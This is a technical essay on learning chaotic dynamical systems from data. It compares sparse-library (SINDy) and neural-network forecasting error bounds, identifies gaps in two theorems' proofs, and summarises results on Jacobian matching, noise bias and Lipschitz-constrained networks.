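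The Lyapunov exponent is an average along a trajectory, whereas the ordinary Lipschitz constant L and the one-sided constant μ are worst cases over all states. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh, 2026) gives the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the Lorenz system's resting state at the origin as 11.83, −2.67 and −22.83, so L is at least 22.8 and μ is at least 11.8. In one time unit, an error typically grows by a factor of about 2.5. The bound based on μ allows a factor of at least 137,000, and the bound based on L allows at least eight billion, mostly because L counts fast shrinking as stretching.

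Even the typical rate defeats long forecasts. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, compare methods by *valid prediction time*, the time until the error first exceeds half the system's standard deviation. They count it in Lyapunov times of 1/λ, about 1.1 time units here, in which an error grows by a factor of e. All the results are for the Lorenz system with noise-free data:

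| method | valid prediction time |
|---|---|
| best recurrent network of the LSTM type | 6 |
| SINDy | 13 |
| best reservoir computers | 13 |
| true equations in a standard solver | 32 to 35 |
| PolyProp, data at ordinary precision | 36 |
| PolyProp, data at 512-bit precision | 105 |

PolyProp, Schötz and Boers' own method, predicts the next state by least squares on all products of the state variables up to a high degree (969 functions at degree 16) and keeps them all. Its error in the first Lyapunov time was about a billion times smaller than that of the method that held the earlier record of 13 Lyapunov times. The logarithmic rule predicts that this would add ln(10⁹) ≈ 21 Lyapunov times, and the actual gain was 23.

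In the table, a reservoir computer predicts accurately for as long as SINDy, and a large library without sparsity does so for much longer than either, although the studies used different amounts of data. A small function class is therefore evidently not necessary for longer predictions on an attractor that noise-free data already cover. When measurements are noisy, error in the starting state limits the prediction time. If that state is wrong by a thousandth of a standard deviation, even the exact equations fail after ln(500) ≈ 6 Lyapunov times.

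### Long-run statistics

For many chaotic systems, almost every starting state in a basin leads to the same long-run averages, so a model can reproduce those averages even after its trajectory has diverged from the true one. The proportion of time that a trajectory spends in each region defines a probability distribution called the *invariant measure*. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) call a model *statistically accurate* if averages along its trajectories match those of the true system. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) trains a model to match the true system's invariant measure, because requiring a close fit at every time step can be too strict for a chaotic system.

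Two common checks are the Lyapunov exponents and the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, showed that a small test error does not guarantee that a model reproduces the true attractor or its Lyapunov exponents. They trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from a Lorenz trajectory to predict the state 0.01 time units ahead. On 8,000 test points, a plain feed-forward network had an average relative error below 5 per cent, but its long-run trajectories looked quite unlike the true attractor. Its leading exponent was roughly right, but the strongly negative one was wrong. Including data from trajectories still approaching the attractor did not fix this.

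What did help was a second term in the training loss, which penalises differences between the Jacobians of the learned and the true one-step map:

| network | loss compares | Wasserstein distance | error in Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | next states | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| plain | next states and Jacobians | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| residual | next states | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| residual | next states and Jacobians | 0.14 | 0.01 |
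| Fourier | next states | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | next states and Jacobians | 1.31 | 0.05 |

A likely reason is that a small, rapid ripple in the learned function hardly changes its values but greatly changes its slopes, which determine whether neighbouring trajectories separate or converge. The two checks also gave different results for the residual network trained only on next states, whose distribution was about as good as the best Fourier network's but whose exponents were badly wrong.

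Park and colleagues support the result with a theorem based on *shadowing*. If a model has small errors in both values and Jacobians all along its predicted trajectory, then for an idealized class of chaotic systems, some true trajectory stays close to the predicted one. That true trajectory starts from a slightly different state, so this does not contradict the exponential separation. It may also be an exceptional trajectory with the wrong averages, so the theorem has to assume that it is not. This assumption failed on a one-dimensional example called the plucked tent map, where the trained model had accurate values and Jacobians but the wrong Lyapunov exponent.

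### Later results

Jacobian matching requires the true Jacobians, which are unavailable when there are only measurements. Ko and colleagues instead use neighbouring data points. They track how a small cloud of points around each measured state stretches and contracts, and train the network to deform the cloud in the same way. This made the learned Jacobians much more accurate, even with noisy data, and the long-run statistics were competitive with those of the best existing methods.

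Kang and colleagues found that matching Jacobians makes failures rare but does not eliminate them. They trained the same network from five random initialisations and ran 1,000 forecasts from each. All 5,000 forecasts failed when the loss used next states alone, compared with 49 when Jacobians were matched. They also traced one failure in a related model. After about 140 time units of normal behaviour, the trajectory passed close to the origin, where the true field would have sent it into one of the lobes. The learned field instead carried it downwards, out of the region covered by the data and into an attractor that does not exist in the real system.

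Such failures have been attributed partly to curvature, since values and slopes at the data points barely constrain how the slopes change in between. The Lorenz field's second derivatives have an overall size of 2 at every state, but those of the network trained only on next states averaged 47. Matching Jacobians along trajectories that start from randomly displaced states, instead of at the data points, removed all failures in the 5,000 forecasts, though this again requires access to the true model. A library of polynomials up to degree two avoids the curvature problem because every function in its class has constant second derivatives. This benefit of a restricted class depends on the true field being quadratic.

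A model can also have good Lyapunov exponents and still behave unrealistically. In a larger system with 396 variables, Kang and colleagues trained networks to supply one term of the equations at one strength of external forcing, then doubled the forcing. A model trained with Jacobian matching reproduced the leading exponents fairly well, but after about 80 time units it jumped to unrealistically large oscillations.

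Library models can also fail in the long run. *Data-driven nonlinear aerodynamics models with certifiably optimal boundedness properties* (Heide, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions from data-driven models of fluid flow, including SINDy models, commonly grow without limit. The paper prevents this with a constraint from physics. In an incompressible flow, the quadratic terms only move energy between variables, so after a suitable shift of coordinates only the constant and linear terms can change the total. If those terms remove energy at every state outside some ball, every trajectory eventually enters the ball and stays there. The method alternates the SINDy regression with an optimisation that checks whether such a ball exists and finds the smallest one. The paper's six-variable model of the flow over an aerofoil is therefore guaranteed to stay bounded, which sparse regression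 alone does not ensure.

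## The error bound for sparse library models

Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues limits how far the forecast of a library model can drift from the truth. It applies when the true vector field is a weighted sum of the p library functions and the user fits the weights by least squares to n estimated derivatives, each with random noise of standard deviation s. If the forecast starts from the exact state, the expected distance between the predicted and the true state at time T is at most of order

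e^(LT) s √(p/n)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the system, and "of order" omits a constant factor. The proof first bounds the error in the coefficients and then converts it into an error in the trajectory. The conversion contains two mistakes, but a more careful trajectory argument corrects both.

### The error in the coefficients

Each state variable has its own regression, so it is enough to look at one. Let A be the library table, with a row for each measurement and a column for each function. Let ξ be the list of true coefficients and y the list of estimated derivatives. The theorem assumes that

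y = Aξ + ε

where the entries of ε are independent, with mean zero and variance s². The least-squares estimate is

ξ̂ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy

Replacing y with Aξ + ε turns the right-hand side into ξ plus a noise term, so

ξ̂ − ξ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀε

The matrix AᵀA is the library's *Gram matrix*. It has p rows and p columns, and each entry is the sum, over all measurements, of the product of two library functions. The expected squared length of the error is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the average of (ξ̂ − ξ)(ξ̂ − ξ)ᵀ. Because the noise entries are independent, the average of εεᵀ is s² times the identity matrix. That leaves s²(AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹, where one Gram matrix cancels against its inverse:

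expected |ξ̂ − ξ|² = s² × trace of (AᵀA)⁻¹

The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of (AᵀA)⁻¹ are the reciprocals of those of AᵀA. Gao and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA is at least cn for some positive constant c. Each of the p reciprocals is then at most 1/(cn), and therefore

expected |ξ̂ − ξ|² ≤ s²p/(cn)

The expected length of the error is at most the square root of this bound. With s = 0.1, p = 10, n = 1,000 and c = 1, the expected squared length is at most 0.0001 and the expected length is at most 0.01. Using four times as much data or halving the noise halves the bound on the length. Making the library four times as large doubles it if c stays the same. Another version of the theorem holds with probability 1 − δ and multiplies the bound by a factor of order √(log(1/δ)). With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the bound of 0.01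 becomes 0.024.

For the eight pendulum measurements and the library 1, θ, ω, θ² and sin θ, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.37, so c is only 0.046. The noise level was 0.028, which gives a bound of 0.10, and the first fit in the worked example was off by 0.085. About four fifths of the expected squared error comes from θ and sin θ, because their columns are very similar over these angles.

### From coefficients to trajectories

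The paper's appendix gives the rate of change of the forecast error as φ(x)·(ξ − ξ̂), where φ(x) is again the list of library values at state x. This formula evaluates the true and learned fields at the same state, but once the forecast has drifted, the true system is at x and the model is at a different state z. If both stayed at the same state, existing errors could not cause further errors, and the total error would grow only in proportion to time. The exponential factor in the theorem comes from the term for the difference between x and z, which the formula omits.

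The appendix then bounds this rate by L|ξ̂ − ξ|, on the grounds that the library is Lipschitz. However, a Lipschitz constant limits how much φ changes between two states, not how large φ is. For example, if an object moves at constant speed and the library contains only the constant function 1, both the system and the library have a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the theorem's bound does not grow with T. Yet an error of 0.01 in the speed puts the forecast off by 0.1 after 10 time units and by 1 after 100.

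The general trajectory argument repairs both mistakes. It allows for the drift with a term of at most L times the distance d between the two states, and adds the error of the learned field at the predicted state z. That error compares the two fields at one state, so it equals φ(z)·(ξ − ξ̂), which is at most M|ξ̂ − ξ| if φ(z) has length at most M everywhere the prediction goes. Grönwall's inequality then gives d(T) ≤ (M/L)(e^(LT) − 1)|ξ̂ − ξ|, and so

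expected d(T) ≤ (M/L)(e^(LT) − 1) s √(p/(cn))

With m state variables, the bound gains a factor of √m because the errors of m regressions add up. As L approaches zero, (e^(LT) − 1)/L approaches T, which is the right answer for the object at constant speed. The theorem therefore has the correct dependence on n, p and s and, for a fixed positive L, the correct exponential growth. The hidden constant contains M/L and 1/√c, either of which can be large. An error d₀ in the starting state would add e^(LT)d₀, which more training data would not reduce.

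Gao and colleagues suggest that the error grows roughly in proportion to time, because the library is bounded. But a bounded library can still have a large L. For example, sin(100x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 100. This approximation holds for less than one time unit for the pendulum, while a small swing takes about six. For the Lorenz system, it fails after a few hundredths of a time unit.

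M is finite only if predictions stay in a bounded region. The paper assumes that any prediction that leaves the domain is moved back into it. For a domain such as a box or a ball, this step never increases the distance to a true state inside, so the bound still holds. Ordinary SINDy forecasts don't include this step, and Heide and colleagues found that the predictions of data-driven flow models often grow without limit.

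The repaired proof also explains extrapolation better than the argument from expressive power does. At any state z, inside or outside the data, the error of the learned field is at most |φ(z)| times |ξ̂ − ξ|. The data determine p coefficients, which determine the field everywhere. Gao and colleagues describe their appendix as an analysis of Rademacher complexity, but the proof of Theorem 1 uses neither that nor the gap between training loss and true loss. It requires the model to be *identifiable*, meaning that only one list of coefficients is compatible with the data. Even then, accuracy can decline quickly away from the data. If the library consists of the powers of x from 1 to x⁵ and the coefficient error is 0.01, the error of the field is at most 0.024 at x = 1 but can reach 2.6 at x = 3.

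### Noise and uninformative data

All of this assumes that the true field lies in the library. If a term is missing, the model can only approximate the field with the remaining functions, and the error stops shrinking as n grows. The theorem's assumptions about the data are also stricter than they look.

Noise in the derivatives is rarely independent. A central difference subtracts the reading before an instant from the reading after it, so each reading enters two estimates with opposite signs, and the errors of those two estimates have a correlation of −0.5. The noise level s also depends on the time step. Messenger and Bortz (2022), in *Asymptotic consistency of the WSINDy algorithm in the limit of continuum data*, note that the mean squared error of a finite-difference derivative is of order σ²/Δt², where σ is the noise in the readings and Δt the time step. If an experimenter records the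 same stretch of motion ten times as densely, n and s both rise tenfold, and s√(p/n) becomes about three times larger. The fitted coefficients need not become less accurate, since much of the noise cancels when the regression adds up neighbouring rows, but a theorem that assumes independence cannot account for this cancellation.

Messenger and Bortz study a variant of SINDy that avoids differentiating the data. This *weak form* multiplies the equation by a smooth bump-shaped function of time and integrates both sides, which moves the derivative from the data onto the bump. It then runs the same kind of thresholded regression on the integrals. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) identifies three remaining sources of error: noise on the left-hand side of the equation, noise from evaluating the library at noisy states, and replacing an integral with a sum.

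Noise in the library is the most serious conflict with the theorem, because the theorem assumes the states are exact. According to *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression* (2025), classical SINDy-type methods share this assumption and attribute all noise to the derivatives. But the user computes the library columns from the same noisy readings. On average, the square of a noisy reading of x is x² + σ², and the cube is x³ + 3σ²x.

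Messenger and Bortz show that as the sampling becomes infinitely dense, the random scatter in the weak-form fit disappears but the shifts stay. If the true equation is dx/dt = −x³ and σ = 0.1, least squares converges to −x³ + 0.03x. The false coefficient is three times the error of 0.01 in the example above, and more data does not reduce it. A threshold of 0.1 would delete the false term, but at σ = 0.2 its coefficient is 0.12 and it stays in the model. For polynomial equations with Gaussian noise, the coefficient error is at most Cσ² times the largest true coefficient, where C is 1 for a quadratic equation, 3 for a cubic one and a little over 10 for one of degree five with small σ. The error is much smaller for sine terms, because noise only rescales a sine column. In the pendulum equation, an error of 0.14 radians in the angle readings changes the sine coefficient by about 1 per cent.

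The constant c depends on where the data lie. *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (Bao and Kutz, 2025) analyses the Gram matrix divided by s², which is the *Fisher information* of the regression. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of coefficients, and no unbiased method can estimate that combination with a variance below one over its eigenvalue. Some eigenvalues become tiny when a trajectory stays close to a low-dimensional part of the state space, or when two library functions, such as x² and xy, rise and fall together along the trajectory. Many different sets of coefficients then fit the data almost equally well, so a false term can get a larger coefficient than a true one, and the threshold can delete the true term.

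In the pendulum example, dividing all the angles by ten would reduce c from 0.046 to about 0.00000005 and raise the standard error of the sine coefficient from 0.04 to about 31.

Bao and Kutz also prove that information from independent trajectories adds up, so another trajectory never lowers any eigenvalue. But the theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue to grow in proportion to n. Once a damped pendulum has come to rest, each further reading raises n by one but gives no information about θ or sin θ. The product cn then stays constant and the bound stops improving.

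### Rates that use sparsity

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary least squares on the whole library. Its proof uses neither a threshold nor the number q of active terms, so the theorem holds equally for a model that keeps all p terms. It therefore cannot explain any advantage of sparse models over dense library models.

If someone revealed the q active terms in advance, the same derivation with only those columns would give an error of order s√(q/n). The standard result in high-dimensional statistics comes close to this without the hint. For the lasso, a least-squares fit with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, the coefficient error is of order

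s √(q log p / n)

The factor log p arises because the method has to find the active terms among p candidates. With s = 0.1, n = 1,000 and two active terms, the formula gives 0.007 for a library of 10 functions and 0.014 for a library of 10,000, up to a constant. Ordinary least squares gives 0.01 for the small library and has no unique solution for the large one. The benefit of sparsity is therefore greatest for large libraries. If 5 of 10 functions are active, q log p is 11.5, which exceeds p = 10, so the sparse rate is no better than the least squares rate.

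The rate also requires independent noise that seldom takes extreme values, columns of comparable size, and a penalty that the user sets in proportion to s√(log p / n). The Gram matrix must respond strongly to changes concentrated on a few coefficients, although its smallest eigenvalue over all directions can be small. Guaranteeing that the lasso also finds the right *terms* typically requires mutual incoherence, which limits how well the active columns can approximate an inactive one. Messenger and Bortz call this condition restrictive because library columns are often correlated. For the eight pendulum states, with columns scaled to equal length, the quantity that mutual incoherence limits is 0.96, and the limit is 1.

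SINDy uses a threshold instead of the lasso penalty, so it does not inherit this rate automatically.

### Convergence of SINDy's thresholding

Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm*, proved that the procedure stops after at most p rounds, provided the library columns are linearly independent. The reason is simple. Each round either deletes at least one term or leaves the set unchanged, and an unchanged set gives the same fit again. After rescaling the table A so that it stretches no vector, the result is a local minimum of

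|Aξ − y|² + λ² × (number of nonzero coefficients)

and each round that changes the coefficients lowers this quantity. The guarantee is weak, though, because *local* minima are easy to find here. Any set of terms whose least-squares coefficients all reach the threshold λ gives one, even if a true term is missing from the set. The best set overall is also a possible stopping point, but the procedure may stop elsewhere.

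With exact data, the first fit already returns the true coefficients, and any λ up to the smallest of them works. With noise, the first round keeps exactly the true terms if and only if λ is greater than every false coefficient in the first fit and no greater than any true one. In the pendulum example, this range of λ is from 0.035 to 0.196. Wendels and Kutz (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of sparse governing equations with parameterized operators*, note that later rounds can still remove false terms, but a true term whose coefficient falls below λ in the first round can never return. They also warn that the range may be empty.

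The coefficient bound shows when thresholding finds the right terms. No single coefficient can be off by more than |ξ̂ − ξ|. If that is less than half the size of the smallest nonzero true coefficient, a threshold λ at the halfway point removes every false term and keeps every true one. If the refitted coefficients also stay above λ, the procedure ends with the right terms and an error of order s√(q/n), as if the user had known those terms from the start. With two active terms out of ten, this error is 2.2 times smaller than when all ten are fitted. In a system whose errors grow like e^(LT), that extends a long forecast by only 0.8/L time units. Deleting false terms can matter far more at new states, where a small leftover term may become large.

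Repeated thresholding and refitting can find the correct terms when a single threshold cannot. In one of Zhang and Schaeffer's examples, three of ten coefficients are 1 and the others are 0. In the first fit, noise lowers one of the true coefficients to 0.88 and raises two that should be 0 to 1.60 and 1.82 in magnitude, so no single threshold separates the true terms from the false ones. With the threshold λ set to 0.7, the first round keeps six terms. Refitting those six and thresholding again leaves exactly the three true ones.

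They also tested the Lorenz system with all 56 polynomial terms up to degree five, using readings every 0.025 time units for 10 time units. At noise variances of 0.1 and 0.5 in the states, the procedure found exactly the seven true terms, with relative coefficient errors of 2.8 and 3.3 per cent. The simulated trajectories followed the true one for about five time units at the lower variance and four at the higher. The coefficient error barely rose when the noise variance increased fivefold, so most of it probably came from the coarse time step. They observe that more noise eventually leads to wrong terms, but their theorems do not specify the noise level at which this happens.

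Messenger and Bortz give such a limit for the weak form. If the library contains the true terms and its noise-free columns are linearly independent, then below a critical noise level, the probability that the method finds exactly the right terms approaches one as the sampling becomes denser. If the nonlinear functions grow fast enough, the method selects false terms with probability one above a critical level. Smoothing the readings first, even with a simple moving average, removes the limit for a wide class of models.

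### Testing the terms that SINDy selects

A user with one noisy data set still has to decide whether a selected term belongs in the model. The usual confidence interval for a regression coefficient assumes the list of terms was fixed in advance. But SINDy keeps terms whose estimated coefficients are large, and some are large only because of noise. Testing them on the same data makes them look more reliable than they are. *PSI-SINDy* (Islam, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) addresses this selection bias together with noise in the library.

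Their method uses a technique called data thinning, which adds artificial noise to a recorded trajectory in such a way that it splits into four statistically independent versions. Each version covers the whole trajectory. With equal shares, its noise has twice the original standard deviation. The four versions have separate jobs:

1. SINDy selects the terms using only the first version.
2. The second supplies the left-hand side of the weak-form equation.
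3. The third supplies the library. A correction removes the average shift from each polynomial, for instance by subtracting the noise variance from x².
4. The fourth supplies another corrected copy of the library, which serves as an *instrument*.

The method uses an instrument because the correction removes the average shift but not the scatter. In a regression on a single column w, least squares divides the sum of w times y by the sum of w². Scatter in w inflates the sum of squares and pulls the coefficient towards zero. If z is a second copy of the column, with errors independent of those in w, the sum of zw has the right average. The method therefore divides the sum of zy by the sum of zw.

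The resulting intervals describe the best coefficients for the selected terms on the noise-free trajectory, which differ from the true coefficients if the selection has missed a term. The guarantee holds in the limit of dense sampling, for one state variable, a fixed polynomial library and independent Gaussian noise of known variance. The tests are exact at any sample size for an auxiliary coefficient defined with the corrected but still noisy library.

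The main simulations used the equation dx/dt = −0.25 − 0.35x + γx² over 8 time units, with noise of 0.06 in the readings and the library 1, x, x² and x³. Islam and colleagues generated 5,000 data sets per setting and examined those in which SINDy selected x². A correct test at the 5 per cent level should reject the true coefficient in 5 per cent of them. With γ = 0, PSI-SINDy rejected it in 4.4 to 5.4 per cent, whereas a version that reused the selection data for the left-hand side rejected it in 7.4 to 8.7 per cent. With sixteen times the data, from 200 to 3,200 readings, the median interval width fell to about a quarter, from 0.385 to 0.096, which matches the 1/√n in Theorem 1.

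Selection was much less reliable. In one comparison, SINDy was given 800 readings with doubled noise and selected x² in 1,382 of 2,000 data sets (69 per cent), even though the true equation had no quadratic term. Splitting the data also made real effects harder to detect. With γ = 0.16 and 800 readings, PSI-SINDy distinguished the quadratic coefficient from its value at γ = 0 in only 65 per cent of the data sets where SINDy selected the term.

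Another experiment removed the corrections one at a time, with γ = 0.2. Ignoring the scatter that remains in the corrected library raised the rejection rate for the true linear coefficient from 5.3 to 7.5 per cent. At the higher noise level of 0.12, leaving the average shift in x² uncorrected raised the rejection rate for the constant term from 5.5 to 11.1 per cent but did not affect the tests for x and x². Messenger and Bortz describe this bias, in which noise adds a constant to x² and the model's constant term absorbs it.

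The method is less reliable when its assumptions do not hold. Islam and colleagues added a sine term, which the polynomial library could not represent, to the true equation. The test for the selected quadratic term then rejected the correct value in 12 per cent of cases. They also applied PSI-SINDy to voltage recordings from eight discharging supercapacitors, where successive errors may be correlated. In simulations based on smoothed versions of these recordings, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the correct value 95 per cent of the time when the noise was independent, but 82 per cent when it was correlated.

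## The error bound for neural networks, and whether the two can be compared

Theorem 2 of Gao and colleagues is the counterpart of Theorem 1 for a network that predicts the next state from recent ones and forecasts by rollout. Suppose the network has k layers of weights with ReLU activations, no layer has a Frobenius norm above B, and the forecast takes H = T/Δt steps of length Δt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the predicted and the true state at time T is then at most of order

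(log n)⁴ B^(k(H+1)) √(k/n) + log(1/δ)/n

The exponent of B grows with the horizon H. With B = 2, k = 3 and H = 10, the factor B^(k(H+1)) is 2³³, or 8.6 billion. Ignoring the logarithms, reducing the first term to 1 requires n = 3 × 2⁶⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁰ samples. Including them, it requires more than 10³⁵. Each further step multiplies the bound by 8 and the number of samples by 64. Gao and colleagues consider this factor the main reason networks have difficulty with long forecasts, and think it also explains why video generators built purely from networks often break physical laws.

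The neural network bound looks much worse than the library bound, mostly because of how the proof measures a network and what each theorem assumes.

### How the proof works

1. **One step.** By the result of Golowich and colleagues, the Rademacher complexity of the network class is at most of order √k Bᵏ/√n.
2. **Stretching.** A layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and ReLU does not stretch distances at all. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most Bᵏ.
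3. **Rollout.** Passing the output through the network once more multiplies the complexity by at most Bᵏ, according to the proof. H such passes give B^(kH) × √k Bᵏ/√n.
4. **Loss.** A general inequality for squared error bounds the true loss by a constant times the training loss, plus a constant times (log n)⁴ × complexity, plus a small term for unrepresentative samples. Gao and colleagues assume that the training loss is negligible and drop it.

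The count of network passes in the third step is one too high. The first prediction already uses the network once, so a forecast of H steps needs only H − 1 more passes. Correcting this alone reduces the number of samples from 2 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁸.

### Gaps in the proof

The third step uses a contraction inequality, which applies when every function in a class feeds into the same fixed function. If the fixed function has Lipschitz constant α, the complexity grows by a factor of at most α, because a fixed function adds no new choices. In a rollout, however, the outer function is the trained network, which changes with its weights.

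The inequality can fail for a class of outer functions. For example, let the inner class contain only the zero function, and let the outer class contain the constants 1 and −1. Constant functions have Lipschitz constant 0, so α is 0 and the inequality implies that the composed class has zero complexity. Its actual complexity is about 0.8/√n, because one of the two constants correlates positively with the random signs unless they sum to zero.

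Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, face the same obstacle in differential equations that combine known terms with a learned one. They note that the usual inequality applies to pointwise composition with a Lipschitz function. It does not directly cover the map from a learned function to its trajectory, because the state at time t depends on the learned function's values along the whole trajectory up to t.

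The proof is simple to repair for ReLU networks. A k-layer ReLU network that receives its own output for H steps is a ReLU network with kH layers and repeated weights. If we ignore the projection discussed below, the first step of the proof applies directly to this deeper network and gives a complexity of order √(kH) B^(kH)/√n. In the example, this is 0.4 times the value in the paper, so the exponential factor remains even without the faulty step.

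The proof has another gap at the end. The fourth step bounds the average *squared* distance, but the theorem gives the same bound for the distance itself. If the average squared distance is 0.01, a typical distance is 0.1. Gao and colleagues first take the square root, which yields a slower rate of n^(−1/4), and then return to the original expression because the squared loss is bounded, but boundedness does not justify this step. The stated rate could still be right, because stronger inequalities for squared error contain the square of the complexity, and the square root of such a bound is again proportional to √(k/n).

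The assumption of negligible training loss matters more than either gap. The proof uses the complexity of H-step predictions, so the training loss must also be the error of H-step predictions, from n independent starting states. Training on pairs of successive states instead minimises the one-step error, which can be tiny even when the H-step prediction is far off. Read this way, the theorem applies to a network that already forecasts H steps almost perfectly on its training data. It bounds the error on new data from the same distribution, but not the error of forecasts longer than those in training.

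The assumption cannot hold for some systems. The networks in the theorem have no constant terms and apply ReLU after the last layer, so their outputs are never negative and always double when the input doubles. Such a network cannot reproduce a pendulum that swings to both sides. Shifting the coordinates and adding a constant input can remove these restrictions, but the network class still needs a low approximation error, just as a library does.

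Theorem 2, like Theorem 1, relies on moving stray predictions back into the domain. If the domain is a ball of radius 1, the error can never exceed 2, while the main term for n = 1,000 in the example is 470 million even without its logarithms. Gao and colleagues say they set stability aside for lack of theoretical tools, and they observe that learned networks often become unstable in long rollouts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover instability, one of the main ways a network's forecast can fail.

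### Weight norms overstate the stretching

A network with a three-dimensional state and three identity-matrix layers returns every non-negative state unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant on those states is 1 after any number of steps. But the Frobenius norm of each layer is √3, so the product of the norms is 5.2 for one step and about 4 × 10⁷¹ for 100 steps.

Spectral norms would give the right answer here, but their product can also be too large in other cases. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together leave the input unchanged, but the product of their spectral norms is 4.

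Frobenius norms give looser bounds on the Lipschitz constant as layers get wider. An identity layer with 64 units has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 8. Wei and colleagues trained plain ReLU networks with hidden layers of 64 units to learn the vector field of the Van der Pol oscillator. They computed an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant with a method that analyses all layers jointly. The bounds averaged 5.3, which is less than the Frobenius norm of a single identity layer of that width.

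By Grönwall's inequality, the true system stretches distances by at most e^(LΔt) in one step. A network that closely matches both the values and slopes of the true motion over that step can have a Lipschitz constant near e^(LΔt). Over H steps the factors multiply to e^(LT), the same factor as in Theorem 1. For the damped pendulum with L = 1.1 and steps of 0.1, the factor is 1.12 per step and 60,000 after ten time units. Over the same 100 steps, the factor B^(kH), with B = 2 and k = 3, is 10⁹⁰.

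Gao and colleagues also argue that the error grows faster with finer time steps, such as those needed for video with more frames per second. This is true of their bound if B stays fixed, but halving the time step also brings the true one-step map closer to the identity. An accurate network run for twice as many steps therefore still stretches distances by about e^(LT) in total. Networks that output the change in the state have an advantage here because each step is the identity plus a small correction.

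### What each theorem assumes

Both bounds are therefore exponential in the horizon, and they differ in what the exponent contains. They also differ in other ways:

| | Theorem 1 (library) | Theorem 2 (network) |
|---|---|---|
| main assumption | the true field is a weighted sum of the library functions | the training loss is negligible |
| what the proof bounds | the error in p coefficients | the average squared error of predictions |
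| growth with the horizon | e^(LT), with L from the true system | B^(k(H+1)), with B a limit on the weights |
| noise-free data | the bound is zero | the bound stays the same |

In the last row, where the derivatives are exact, Theorem 1 guarantees a perfect forecast as soon as the data identify the coefficients, whereas Theorem 2 still requires 10²⁰ samples. The difference arises because Theorem 1 assumes that the class contains the true field and that the data identify it. Suppose we made the same assumptions for a network, so that the true field is a network of known architecture and the data determine its P weights, apart from the order of the hidden units. Classical statistics would then give an error of order s√(P/n) for large n, which has the same form as the library's s√(p/n). P is usually much larger than p, so the library would keep an advantage, but not an enormous one.

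Another way to make the comparison fairer is to treat the library as Theorem 2 treats networks, using the worst function in the class instead of the true system. For the pendulum, the library is 1, θ, ω, θ² and sin θ. If angles go up to 2 radians and the coefficient vector in each equation has length at most 1.1, the class includes a field with a Lipschitz constant of 6.4, compared with L = 1.1 for the true field. Over ten time units, this raises the growth factor from e¹¹, or about 60,000, to about e⁶⁴, or 10²⁸.

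Verma and Kumar (2025), in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, quote a 2023 capacity bound by Marion for fields that, like library models, are sums of fixed functions with adjustable coefficients. If the coefficients are constant in time, the bound falls as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. But its constant grows exponentially with the product of the limit on the coefficients and the Lipschitz constant of the functions, and the exponent is proportional to the time horizon.

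Even a fair comparison of upper bounds would not show which method forecasts better. Gao and colleagues suggest that networks *need* exponentially more samples, but the paper does not prove the lower bound on network error that this claim requires.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

The networks that Wei and colleagues propose avoid the product of norms. Each hidden layer uses a pair of matrices constrained so that the layer cannot increase the distance between any two inputs. A standard formula, the Cayley transform, produces such pairs from unconstrained matrices, so ordinary gradient descent can train the networks. The last layer scales the result to keep the whole network's Lipschitz constant within a limit chosen in advance, at any depth. Wei and colleagues compared this design with plain networks and with networks whose training loss penalizes the Lipschitz constant. The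 table gives the upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, averaged over four training runs.

| learned field | true field (estimated) | plain network | network with penalty | network with fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear system | 2.01 | 18.9 | 14.2 | 2.01 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.65 | 5.3 | 17.2 | 4.02 |
| friction in a robot arm | 0.59 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 2.55 |

The penalty did not control the constant reliably, and on the oscillator the penalised networks did three times worse than plain ones. Training with the penalty estimates the constant only from the available data points. With a quarter of the data, the penalised networks had a test loss of 0.0080 on the linear system, compared with 0.0055 for plain networks and 0.0054 for those with a fixed limit. But when Wei and colleagues set the fixed limit far below the constant of the true field, the network could no longer fit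 the data.

The linear system also shows how little an upper bound on forecast error can reveal about a method. The system is dx/dt = −0.2x + 2y, dy/dt = −2x − 0.2y, for states between −3 and 3. Treating the estimated derivatives as exact, Wei and colleagues could guarantee that the plain network's field was never off by more than 2.36 in this region. As long as the forecast stays inside it, the Grönwall argument gives three valid bounds on the error after one time unit:

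- 20 million, using the network's Lipschitz constant of 18.9
- 7.6, using the true system's Lipschitz constant of 2.01
- 2.1, using the true system's one-sided constant of −0.2

The first of these calculations gives 1.6 for the network with a fixed limit, less than one ten-millionth of the value for the plain network, although the two networks' test losses on the full data differ by less than 1 per cent.

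The fixed limit did improve forecasts. Across 100 simulated trajectories per system, these networks had the smallest average error of the three designs. But all the trajectories started in the region the networks were trained to fit, so this is evidence only about accuracy within that region.

### Bounds that grow slowly with the horizon

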